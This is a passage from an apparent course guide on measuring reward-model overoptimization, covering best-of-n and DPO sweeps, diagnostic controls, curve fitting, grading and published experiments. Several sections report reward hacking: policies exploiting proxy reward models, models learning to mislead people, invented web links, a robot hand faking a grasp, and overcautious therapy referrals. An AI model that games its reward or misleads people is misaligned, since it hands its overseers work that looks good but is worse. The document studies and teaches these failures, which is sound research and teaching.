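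A trained policy's curve should not be plotted on the same KL axis as the best-of-n curve. For example, if training raises the share of responses that open with "Sure!" from 5 to 100 per cent and changes nothing else, the KL distance from the reference policy rises by log 20, or 3.0 nats, which is about the KL distance of best-of-n at n = 53. If the opening doesn't affect either reward model's scores, both rewards stay the same. Best-of-n never increases KL distance through changes that affect neither reward, so a peak at a larger KL distance doesn't mean that a trained policy is safer.

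Putting proxy reward on the horizontal axis avoids this problem, because both methods optimize it and irrelevant drift doesn't raise it. Students plot gold reward on the vertical axis and add a diagonal line where the two rewards are equal. A point's vertical distance below the line is the proxy–gold gap. In the 2022 experiment, the two methods looked much more alike on this kind of plot. They can still differ in gold reward at the same proxy reward, since they may reach it through different kinds of response. Such a difference is more informative than a difference at the same KL.

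### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the target policy T in reverse. If T multiplies each response's probability by exp(λ × reward) / Z, the reward must equal β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels:

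loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues tested whether overoptimization still occurs when there is no proxy score to exploit. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 comparisons using seven values of β. Besides DPO, they tried two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

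Instead of a gold reward, they used the win rate, which is the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Most runs with weak penalties peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline under IPO.

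The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL distance, fitted about as well as the formula, so these data don't distinguish the formula from a parabola like the one for best-of-n. With 256 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Training statistics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on the comparisons had little or no relationship with win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can minimize the loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy has scaled the probabilities of those two by the same factor. A policy that splits its probability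 between them therefore gets no lower a loss than one that gives almost everything to the third, which nobody has judged.

People provided the labels in this study and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the fall could reflect a difference between their standards. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* by using one gold reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model also summarized Reddit posts. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the proposed fixes peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse.

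They argue that DPO's built-in penalty approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference. They therefore give a comparison more weight, up to a cap, when the current policy is more likely than the reference policy to write its two responses. With these weights, the gold win rate did not fall, and the policy settled at a d of about 5.5, or a KL divergence of about 30 nats. Students who implement this will need to correct the paper's formula for the cap, which has a maximum where it needs a minimum.

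*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes another DPO variant. It reports that, across four values of β from 0.5 to 0.01, the variant's best result on dialogue data was better than ordinary DPO's best.

### When the extra compute is worth it

Reweighting takes seconds, so it is worth trying in any class that has a scored pool. The training estimates below use the same assumptions as the earlier one-card budget, except that the policy has 0.5 billion parameters, because full training of a larger one may not fit in 24 GB. The same policy also has to generate the training pairs and the best-of-n pool. The reinforcement learning estimate assumes 300 steps of 256 responses, without the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

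| Method | Training, one run | Sampling and scoring checkpoints, one run | Six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | None | None beyond the existing pool | Not needed |
| DPO on 10,000 gold-labelled pairs | 15 minutes | About 1.4 hours | 10 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 hours | About 1.4 hours | 23 hours |

DPO is the less compute-intensive way to get a curve from a trained policy, and it can reuse the proxy's training pairs. With so few pairs, a class will probably need a small β, such as 0.01, and perhaps several passes over the data to see the gold reward fall. The DPO plot will have no proxy line, because the class's proxy isn't used in training.

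Reinforcement learning is worth the extra GPU hours if the course already teaches it, if students want to know what the KL penalty does, or if best-of-n can't optimize the proxy reward far enough to reach the turning point. It suits a project of several weeks better than a single assignment, because an unstable run can also lower the gold reward. An instructor who only wants to show the gold reward falling would do better to use those hours on more prompts or more proxy seeds for the best-of-n sweep.

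## Diagnosing a disappointing curve and grading the work

A first best-of-n sweep may produce something other than a rise followed by a fall. Before retraining anything, students can check their code with three control sweeps. Each one changes the proxy scores that go into the estimator, and each takes seconds on the existing pool:

1. Use random numbers as the proxy scores. The gold line should stay flat, apart from noise.
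2. Use the gold rewards as the proxy scores. The gold line should rise at every n, and no other way of choosing can beat it.
3. Keep the real proxy scores, but give the highest scores to the worst 1 per cent of each pool by gold reward. The gold line has to fall by about n = 256, where more than 90 per cent of samples contain one of these responses.

The second and third controls use the gold reward in the selection step, so they test only the code. If all three controls give the expected results, the problem is in the proxy, the labels or the prompts.

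| What the plot shows | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gold never falls | n too small | Fit the curve and see whether the predicted peak lies just past the end of the sweep |
| | Proxy too good | Rescore the same pool with an earlier checkpoint of the proxy; gold should turn sooner |
| | Labels too clean | Flip 25 per cent of the training labels and retrain |
| | Gold and proxy too alike | Score the winners with a reward model from another family |
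| Gold never rises | Proxy near chance | Check whether held-out accuracy is within two standard errors of 50 per cent |
| | Reversed labels | Print ten training pairs with their raw gold scores |
| Gold falls at once | Proxy overrates a common kind of response | Read the winners at n = 2 and n = 4 |
| | Truncated responses | Plot the share of winners that reach the token limit |
| Gold jumps about | Too few prompts | Plot two random halves of the prompts separately |
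| | Leaked test prompts | Search for long word sequences shared with training prompts, and plot those prompts separately |
| Gold rises, but a wide gap opens from the start | Mismatched scales | Recompute the proxy's unit from the validation pairs |

### When gold never falls

The earlier proxy checkpoint is the best first test because it needs no new responses or gold scores. If the gold score peaks and then falls with a proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons but not with one trained on 10,000, the pool and the gold model are fine, and the better proxy's peak probably lies beyond the range of the sweep. Flipping labels comes second because it takes a new training run.

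If the gold score keeps rising under both weakened proxies, the proxy and gold models may share a bias, for instance toward bullet points. Students can score the winners at n = 1, 64 and 512 with an unrelated reward model, which takes only 300 scores for 100 prompts. If its scores fall while the gold scores rise, that suggests a flaw the gold model can't detect, but it is only a hint because the unrelated model has its own biases. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

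### When gold never rises, or falls at once

If the same faulty line of code reverses the labels on both the training and the validation pairs, a proxy can score 70 per cent on validation while agreeing with the gold model only 30 per cent of the time. Students should therefore compute accuracy from the raw gold scores, not the stored labels.

Multiplying the proxy scores by −1 and rerunning the sweep can wrongly suggest that the labels are reversed. In Wahi's five-output example, the second proxy overrates the most common output, which is also the worst. Reversing that proxy raises the mean gold reward from 0.309 at n = 1 to 0.438 at n = 2, even though the labels are correct. Looking at ten pairs shows whether the labels are actually reversed.

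To check for truncation, students can redraw the curve using only the prompts on which fewer than 5 per cent of responses reach the token limit. If the fall disappears, truncation probably caused it. Leaked prompts are harder to spot because they usually make the proxy look better than it is and delay the fall. They make the curve change shape when students draw a different set of test prompts, because the share of familiar prompts in the average changes.

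### Falls that are not real

A fall can also be an artefact of noise at the largest n or of a peak picked for its luck. Measuring the fall on held-out prompts, as described earlier, guards against the lucky peak. Suppose that 100 prompts give these invented results:

| | Gold at n = 32 | Gold at n = 128 | Gold at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 prompts | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Other 50 prompts | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
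| All 100 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The full curve peaks at n = 32 and appears to fall by 0.11. The first half also peaks at n = 32, and the second half falls by only 0.05 from there to n = 512. The second half peaks at n = 128, and the first half falls by 0.07 from there to n = 512. The held-out estimate is the average of these two falls, 0.06, so nearly half of the apparent fall came from choosing the peak after seeing the data. Under the assumptions used earlier for 100 prompts and pools of 1,024, the standard error of a fall measured at n = 512 is about 0.07, which is larger than the estimate itself, so this class has not shown overoptimization.

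A held-out half doesn't protect against an error that affects every prompt or correct for a changing set of prompts. If the gold service times out on some long responses and the code silently drops those prompts at large n, the average changes because it covers different prompts. Dropping one of 100 prompts lowers the mean by 0.15 if its raw gold scores are 15 points above the rest, even though no response has changed. Subtracting each prompt's mean first removes most of this effect, but students should still print the number of prompts behind every point.

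Researchers also make mistakes in their setups. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans Via RLHF*, an ICLR 2025 paper, argued that RLHF can unintentionally train models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a review of the paper's code, attributes much of the evidence to major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. The reviewers corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support there for the paper's claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

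### Fitting the curve and testing the fit

The best-of-n formula, R = αd − βd², has two constants, and students can estimate them with a calculator. Suppose that a class measures these gold rewards, again invented, after subtracting the mean at n = 1:

| n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.439 | 0.798 | 1.097 | 1.355 | 1.580 | 1.782 |
| Gold reward R | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
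| R/d | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.517 | 0.430 | 0.354 |

Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − βd, so the bottom row should form a straight line when plotted against d, and it very nearly does. Between the two ends, R/d drops by 0.488 while d grows by 1.343, so β is roughly 0.36.

Least squares uses all six points. The best α and β satisfy

α × Σd² − β × Σd³ = ΣdR

α × Σd³ − β × Σd⁴ = Σd²R

With the numbers filled in, these become

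9.5405α − 14.0020β = 4.4899

14.0020α − 21.5728β = 6.2172

The solution is α = 1.005 and β = 0.364. The fitted curve peaks at d = 1.38, or n ≈ 17, with a height of 0.69.

None of this yet supports the formula, because most smooth curves with two constants will pass close to six points that follow a smooth trend. A better test is to predict gold reward at an n not used in the fit, as Gao and colleagues did on a much larger scale. Students should test a rival formula the same way. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, R = d(α − β log d), is convenient because it also has two constants and students can fit it by replacing d² with d log d.

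| Data used in the fit | Quadratic, predicted R at n = 512 | Rival, predicted R at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 to 16 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| n = 2 to 64 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Suppose the class then measures 0.43 at n = 512, with a standard error of 0.07. The quadratic fitted up to n = 64 misses this value by about half a standard error, and the rival misses it by nearly three. The fits up to n = 16 are more instructive because the rival stays within 0.02 of every measured point there, so a student who judged it by its fit alone would have had no reason to doubt it.

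The test is not quite fair when fitting and prediction use the same pool of responses, because the estimates at different n share responses. It is stricter to fit on half of the prompts, predict the other half, and then swap the halves.

Gao and colleagues treat the difference between α and the slope of the proxy line as a measure of regressional Goodhart, the loss to ordinary noise. Students can't use it this way on the scale recommended earlier for class use, because multiplying the proxy scores by b has already removed most of this difference. If the two slopes are nearly equal, the rescaling worked, but the proxy may still be noisy.

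### Naming the flaw

Students can tell from the scores that the proxy overrates something, but they have to read responses to find out what. The most useful responses come from the prompts on which gold reward fell furthest between the peak and n = 512. They can look for long, confident answers that are no more helpful and for repeated rare tokens that happen to trigger high scores, both of which Lambert's lecture describes. Gao and colleagues also mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

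"The answers got worse" is not a diagnosis. Students should turn their impression into a feature that a program can count, such as words, bullet points or apologies, and then take three steps:

1. Pass the feature to the estimator in place of the gold rewards and plot its average among the winners at every n. Prompts that suggested the idea shouldn't also confirm it, so this plot uses the other half.
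2. Edit 20 ordinary responses to add more of the feature and no information, for example by appending a sentence that restates the question. Score both versions with both models. If the proxy score rises and the gold score doesn't, the proxy rewards the feature itself.
3. Remove the feature's influence from the proxy scores with a straight-line fit within each prompt, and rerun the sweep. If the fall shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10, the feature accounts for something like 60 per cent of it.

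The second step matters because a feature can accompany high scores without causing them. Even if the proxy does reward length, that need not lower the gold reward, as with the bonus for bold type discussed earlier. Length can explain a fall in gold reward only if gold reward declines among the longest responses. Students can check this with a scatter plot of gold reward against length for the pool, after subtracting each prompt's mean.

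### What student projects have found

Published student work that plots a learned proxy against a gold reward seems to be rare. The nearest exercise is in ARENA, a hands-on AI safety engineering curriculum, whose RLHF notebook has students train GPT-2 with PPO on a reward that counts full stops. *PPO and RLHF*, a page from the ARENA-based course arena-in-12-weeks, reports that without a KL penalty, the model learns to write "U.S.", "Python 2.7.12" and short, choppy sentences until the text no longer reads like language. Adding the penalty lets the model raise its score while still sounding like the original model.

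The exercise is best for teaching students to read the generated text alongside the reward and the KL distance, as the page advises. It has an exact proxy reward but no gold reward. An instructor could add one that counts only sentences of at least five words, excluding abbreviations and fragments. The gold reward would then probably fall as these crowded out real sentences.

*RLHF GPT2* (2025) is a write-up by someone who started the ARENA material because of an interest in reward hacking. It covers implementing PPO from scratch with a reward for sentiment in film reviews, and adds an adaptive KL penalty.

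*Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a short research post, is closer to a class sweep. Its author trained classifiers on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and ran best-of-n on 1,000 separate problems. The share of correct answers often rose and then fell, even though the author trained the classifiers on the same kind of data and chose the settings with the highest validation accuracy. Some combinations of models showed no such turn, so an instructor may not see a decline in every run.

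Stanford's 2026 list of *CS224R Final Projects* includes *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* and *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, which received an honourable mention and examines whether a probe for correctness is safe to use in training. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. *Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Kaushik and Goyal, 2026) also uses Countdown, comparing three stages of training for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Since a program can check every Countdown answer, a class could train a proxy on such a model's solutions and plot an exact gold line with almost no extra work.

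### Grading the work

If the grade depends on how good the curve looks, students have a reason to try seeds, prompts and settings until they get a good one. They would then be overoptimizing the grade, which is itself a proxy, so the scheme below gives no marks for the shape of the curve.

| What the student hands in | Marks |
|---|---|
| A prediction, with reasons, made before seeing any gold rewards for the test prompts | 20 |
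| The control sweeps, and a list of what stayed fixed between runs | 15 |
| Gold and proxy lines with intervals over prompts, and separate curves for at least three proxy seeds | 20 |
| A held-out estimate of the fall, and a fit tested at an unseen n | 15 |
| A flaw named, measured and tested by editing responses | 15 |
| An account of why the result differed from the prediction, or why it did not | 15 |

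A prediction should give ranges for the proxy's accuracy, the n at which gold reward peaks, and how far gold reward falls by n = 512. It should also name a result that would prove the prediction wrong. "Gold will rise and then fall" is too vague to earn many marks. The marks are for precision and reasoning, so a student who predicted a peak between n = 8 and n = 64 and found none can still get all 20.

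A student whose gold line never fell can also get full marks for the rest. A good account of a null result gives more detail than "We found no overoptimization." For example, it might report that the held-out fall was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.16, and that the sweep could reliably detect only falls of about 0.2. It might also report that the controls worked and that a weaker checkpoint turned at n = 20 on the same pool, which suggests that the proxy was good. If no proxy turned, the student can still measure how strongly winners at large n show the suspected flaw.

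EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a good professional example of how to report a disappointing result. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but had more trouble than expected getting models to exploit them through reinforcement learning. They report this openly and suggest it happened because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. They support this explanation by comparing Qwen 3 with GPT-OSS models, which generalised the habit much more readily after supervised fine-tuning.

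Existing courses already reward some of this. Stanford's CS 234 gives 19 points for the write-up and 8 for code in the preference-learning part of its assignment, and elsewhere in the assignment it asks students whether their standard error is high and how they could get a better estimate. The CS 224R project handout warns that students often try to build the best model when they should be finding the strengths and weaknesses of what they tried. But the project also gives extra credit to the top of a leaderboard, which encourages students to focus on building the best model. A leaderboard would be particularly unsuitable here, because students would win on gold reward by avoiding the overoptimization they are meant to study.

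### When AI agents can write the code

A coding agent can now write the estimator, training script, plots and a fluent report for this exercise, so passing tests and a working plot are weak evidence that a student understands the code or the plot. Stanford's 2025 rules for the CS 224R project banned AI tools from the initial implementation but allowed them as an aid in the extension, where students had to document what the tools had done. Under the same rules, teaching assistants may not look at students' code, so enforcing the ban must depend largely on trust.

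It is more practical to let students use agents for all the code and grade them on what they decide and can explain. The instructor first releases the test responses without gold rewards. Students submit their prediction and their proxy scores, which they can't change afterward, and only then receive the gold rewards. An agent may help write the prediction, but this order prevents both the agent and the student from looking up the answer or tuning the proxy to it.

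Students should also be responsible for checking the agent's work. They can submit the four-response example worked by hand, for which the estimator must return 0.675, 0.733, 0.575 and 0.400, and a record of any error they found. For comparisons between training runs, arena-in-12-weeks lists what to hold fixed: the starting checkpoint, prompts, seed, sampling settings, response length, batch size, number of updates and the definitions of everything logged. This list works equally well as instructions to an agent.

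The instructor can then talk with each student for ten minutes about the student's own plot instead of marking code. Useful questions, such as why multiplying every proxy score by ten doesn't change the gold line, or how doubling the pool to 2,048 responses would affect the estimate at n = 512, have short answers that follow from the method.

Large classes can use a supervised test instead. The instructor gives each student a small results file with one planted fault, such as reversed labels, a truncated tail, or two prompts missing at large n. Students have half an hour to find it without an agent. Some files should have no fault but still show a gold line that never falls.

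## How faithfully small-scale curves reproduce the published ones

If a class's gold reward rises and then falls, the class has reproduced the shape of the 2022 plot. That result leaves open whether small open models behave like OpenAI's closed ones when a gold model scores the responses, and whether a curve drawn with a gold model of any size resembles what happens when people judge them.

### The 2022 curves with open models

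Coste and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2022 experiment with public models. Their policy is a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies are Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations, used it to generate two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. They kept one copy of the labels intact and flipped a quarter of the labels in another. They trained each proxy for five epochs, ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), and ran PPO for 3,000 steps.

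When the researchers varied the proxy's size and the number of comparisons, the gold curves followed the same trends as in 2022. They call this a qualitative reproduction, and they drew the best-of-n curves with flipped labels, which make the fall in gold reward easier to see. The match is still informative because the gold model here comes from a different family than the policy and proxies, so a shared origin can't explain the curves' shape. In 2022, the policy, proxies and gold model all came from the GPT-3 line.

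The positions of the PPO peaks are not comparable. Coste and colleagues estimate PPO's KL distance as half the average squared log-ratio between the two policies, which is accurate only when the log-ratios are small. If the formula is applied to whole responses, a response with a log-ratio of 10 nats counts as 50.

The researchers mainly wanted to prevent the fall. They trained five copies of each proxy with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose three proxies score one response 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and another 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The second response scores higher by the mean (1.2 to 1.0), but the first scores higher by the minimum (0.9 to 0.2) and by the mean minus half the variance (1.0 to 0.4).

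Under best-of-n, the gold reward did not fall when the researchers used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, with or without flipped labels, but it did fall when they used the mean score with flipped labels. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to 75 per cent higher than that of single proxies, but such percentages depend on where zero lies on the gold scale. Win rates are easier to interpret. With flipped labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' responses beat those of single proxies about 58 per cent of the time.

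With PPO, the two cautious ways of combining scores only reduced the fall in gold reward. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the fall and barely lowered the gold reward achieved. With a single proxy, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a penalty that strong may stop the policy before it reaches the peak.

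A class that has trained proxy reward models with several seeds can test ensembles of them on its scored pool in seconds. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

### An experiment in which gold reward levelled off

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fall doesn't always appear. The experiment used policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. Its gold reward averages the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Best-of-n used 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a small KL penalty, on all four pairings of Qwen and Llama policies and proxies.

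Under best-of-n, the gold reward did not rise and then fall for n up to 256. Under reinforcement learning, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. In the main runs, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

The researchers therefore measure the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't back:

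unbacked share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

The proxy and gold gains are both measured in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share, meaning the part of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain, is 40 per cent. At the end of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41 and 66 per cent.

Some of that is noise. The proxies' scores correlate with the gold reward at about 0.71, so noise alone would leave roughly 29 per cent unbacked on this scale. Best-of-n was close to that level, with 24 to 37 per cent unbacked at 4 nats. Reinforcement learning ended well above it, which suggests that the policies had learned to exploit the proxies. The 29 per cent estimate is rough because the correlation mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts.

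Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in two runs with stronger penalties. This is weak evidence, because a fall of 0.067 is within the range of the main runs. The quality of the proxies may matter as much. Their proxies matched the gold ranking in about 80 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 60 to 75 per cent for those that Coste and colleagues trained, although Wang and colleagues had left out pairs with nearly equal gold scores.

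Each of these reinforcement learning runs took 30 to 35 A100 hours, so a class that trains a policy overnight and gets a plateau may not have made a mistake.

### Which features recur

The table compares the two experiments with the 2022 original and with two others described earlier, one using AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators (Dubois and colleagues) and one using direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues).

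| Feature | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain follows a curve in √KL | Yes, one formula per method | Plotted on that scale, no formula | Not tested | Two formulas fit about equally well | Plotted on that scale, no formula |
| Gold reward falls | Yes, under both methods | Yes, more clearly with flipped labels | Only with enough flipped labels | Yes | No fall under best-of-n, a plateau under RL |
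| Turning point | Later with larger proxies | Before n = 12,500 in the runs that fell | About n = 16 | Often after a quarter of the data | None by n = 256 |
| Larger proxy | Later peak, gentler fall | Similar trend | Not tested | No proxy; the largest policy fell least under one method | Not tested |
| More comparisons | Higher gold reward, less overoptimization | Similar trend | Not tested | Not tested | Unbacked share at n = 64 drops from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000 |
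| KL penalty | Works like early stopping | Prevents the fall, at a cost with a single proxy | Not tested | Most runs with weak penalties peaked early | May explain the plateau |

Students are most likely to reproduce the early rise, but it is also the least informative part of the curve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training. They explain that a small change in the policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size, but changes the KL distance in proportion to its square. Suppose that two replies are equally likely and only one earns a reward of 1. Raising that reply's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.05 to the average reward and produces a KL distance of 0.005 nats. Raising it to 0.60 instead adds 0.10 and produces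 a distance of 0.020 nats. The reward gain doubles while the KL distance quadruples, whatever the model. An early rise that is straight when plotted against √KL is therefore weak evidence that a class has reproduced the 2022 result.

The benefit of more comparisons is better supported than the effect of proxy size. It appears in every study in the table that varied the number of comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues found it too. Fewer studies have tested proxy size, but Coste and colleagues saw the 2022 trend again with different models.

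Gold reward starts to fall earlier with flipped labels, small proxies or weak KL penalties, while an accurate proxy can delay the fall past the end of a sweep. The n at the peak therefore depends on the combination of policy, proxy, data and labels. A peak at n = 20 in a class experiment neither confirms nor contradicts a published peak at n = 500.

A class-sized run cannot reproduce some published results, including the smooth change of α and β with proxy size. The largest 2022 proxy had 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. If β changes with the logarithm of size, comparing proxies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters covers only 15 per cent of that range, and differences between seeds could easily hide the change. Smaller proxies work better, since the three Pythia proxies cover about three-quarters of the range and the two smallest train in minutes.

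A class also can't say much about the effect of policy size. Even the 2022 evidence on it comes from only two policies. Measuring the effect of a KL penalty takes several long training runs at each setting, and the published results leave room for disagreement about that effect.

### Curves judged by people

The best-known version of the curve measured with human judgments is older than the gold-model version. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They used PPO with a range of KL penalties to produce policies at different distances from the starting model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people.

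Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences became anti-correlated with its predictions. The rise and fall therefore isn't an artefact of using a gold model, and a person can see it in the text.

The researchers also ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, and had people judge the results. Besides learned reward models, they optimized ROUGE, an exact rule that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any learned model. The ROUGE experiment resembles a class exercise with a hand-written proxy, except that people judge the results.

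Another 2022 finding also has human support. Stiennon and colleagues report that best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average proxy reward, although PPO had moved further in KL distance. They mention this only in a remark, without the data. Gao and colleagues later saw much the same with a gold model.

In the split-data experiment described earlier, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic worked with conversations and used a second reward model to check the first. They tested seven policy sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and at every size the second model eventually scored the policy lower than the first did. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. However, no people judged these policies in the experiment.

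In a separate test, crowdworkers talked with several versions of a policy saved during training, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Overoptimization doesn't explain the whole difference, because much of it disappeared when the researchers scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations instead of the held-out prompts. Those conversations had developed differently from the ones in the test set, and the reward model gave the policy lower scores on them.

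Human ratings also don't always fall. With a 52-billion-parameter reward model, crowdworkers' ratings kept improving as n increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The KL divergence at n = 64 is 3.2 nats (the paper gives 4.2, which is log 64 without the correction term). A class with a strong proxy and a short sweep should expect continued improvement too.

Human judgement also becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two labellers agreed on pairs of summaries from the same model:

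| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labellers agree | The larger reward model agrees with a labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 69% | 71% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 71% | 70% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 60% | 62% |

The 60 per cent figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the drop in agreement between labellers is uncertain, but the drop for the reward model is clear. An optimized policy's summaries are probably more alike, which makes it harder to pick the better one. A curve based on human judgements would therefore need more judgements per point at its right-hand end than at its left.

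### Labels and what people want

Two separate errors can come between a proxy's score and what people want:

proxy − what people want = (proxy − label) + (label − what people want)

Here "label" means the standard behind the training labels. In a class exercise that standard is the gold reward, so the plot shows the first bracketed term. The second term is zero because the experiment defines the gold reward as what people want, but it can be large outside the experiment.

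Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Suppose a gold model trained on such choices gives a bonus for any link. A proxy that learns this bonus correctly will select more invented links as n grows, and the proxy and gold lines on the plot will rise together even though anyone who clicks on the links will find the responses getting worse.

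Gao and colleagues cite an older example in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The judges labeled sincerely, but they based their labels on what they could see.

The question labellers answer can also be too narrow. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two. The reward model learned from this data what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a sensitive question looks like. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to optimizing too hard for harmlessness.

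Better labelling can reduce the second bracket. An earlier summarization project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions and checking their work throughout. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. At Anthropic, researchers mostly relied on crowdworkers' own intuitions, and the two groups agreed about 63 per cent of the time. The tasks also differed, so the training may explain only part of the gap.

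### Gold and proxy models with shared ancestry

A gold model can hide errors even when it was trained on good labels, because the proxy may make the same ones. Let t be the quality that people care about, with a variance of 1. The proxy's score is t plus an error, the gold score is t plus another error, and each error has variance s². Let c be the correlation between the two errors. If everything is normal and the errors don't depend on t, then every extra unit of proxy reward brings on average

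real quality: 1 / (1 + s²)

gold reward: (1 + cs²) / (1 + s²)

With s² = 1 and c = 0.5, real quality rises by 0.5 and gold reward by 0.75. The plotted gap between proxy and gold is 0.25, while the gap between proxy and real quality is 0.5. In general, the plotted gap is the real gap multiplied by 1 − c.

In the exercise, some correlation between the proxy's errors and the gold model's is unavoidable because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. Shared pretraining can add more, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models that shared pretraining made correlated errors. Correlated errors also limit the ensembles that Coste and colleagues used, whose five members differ only in their random seeds. If all five overrate the same response, neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals it.

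The best available measurement suggests that sharing a model family with the gold model has little effect on its own. Wang and colleagues used two gold models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Each proxy's correlations with the two differed by at most 0.03, so a Qwen proxy was hardly closer to the Qwen gold model than to the Llama one. But both gold models come from the same release, they correlate with each other at 0.925, and every proxy was trained on their average. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors that come from shared preference data.

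Proxies slightly favored responses from their own model family, rating them 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher, relative to the gold reward, than proxies from other families did. This bonus was already present at n = 1 and barely grew with n, so subtracting the mean at n = 1, as a class does anyway, removes most of it. Policies trained with reinforcement learning did not exploit proxies from their own family more than unrelated ones.

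A class should still take its gold model from a different family than its proxy when doing so has no downside. If the class must choose between a gold model from a different family and a more accurate one, these results support choosing the more accurate one.

### How policies exploited their proxies, and what audits changed

Wang and colleagues found serious changes in their trained policies' behaviour even though their gold curve levelled off. They asked the policies 300 factual questions, along with questions about 300 invented items such as studies, laws and novels. An honest answer about an invented item would be that it can't be verified.

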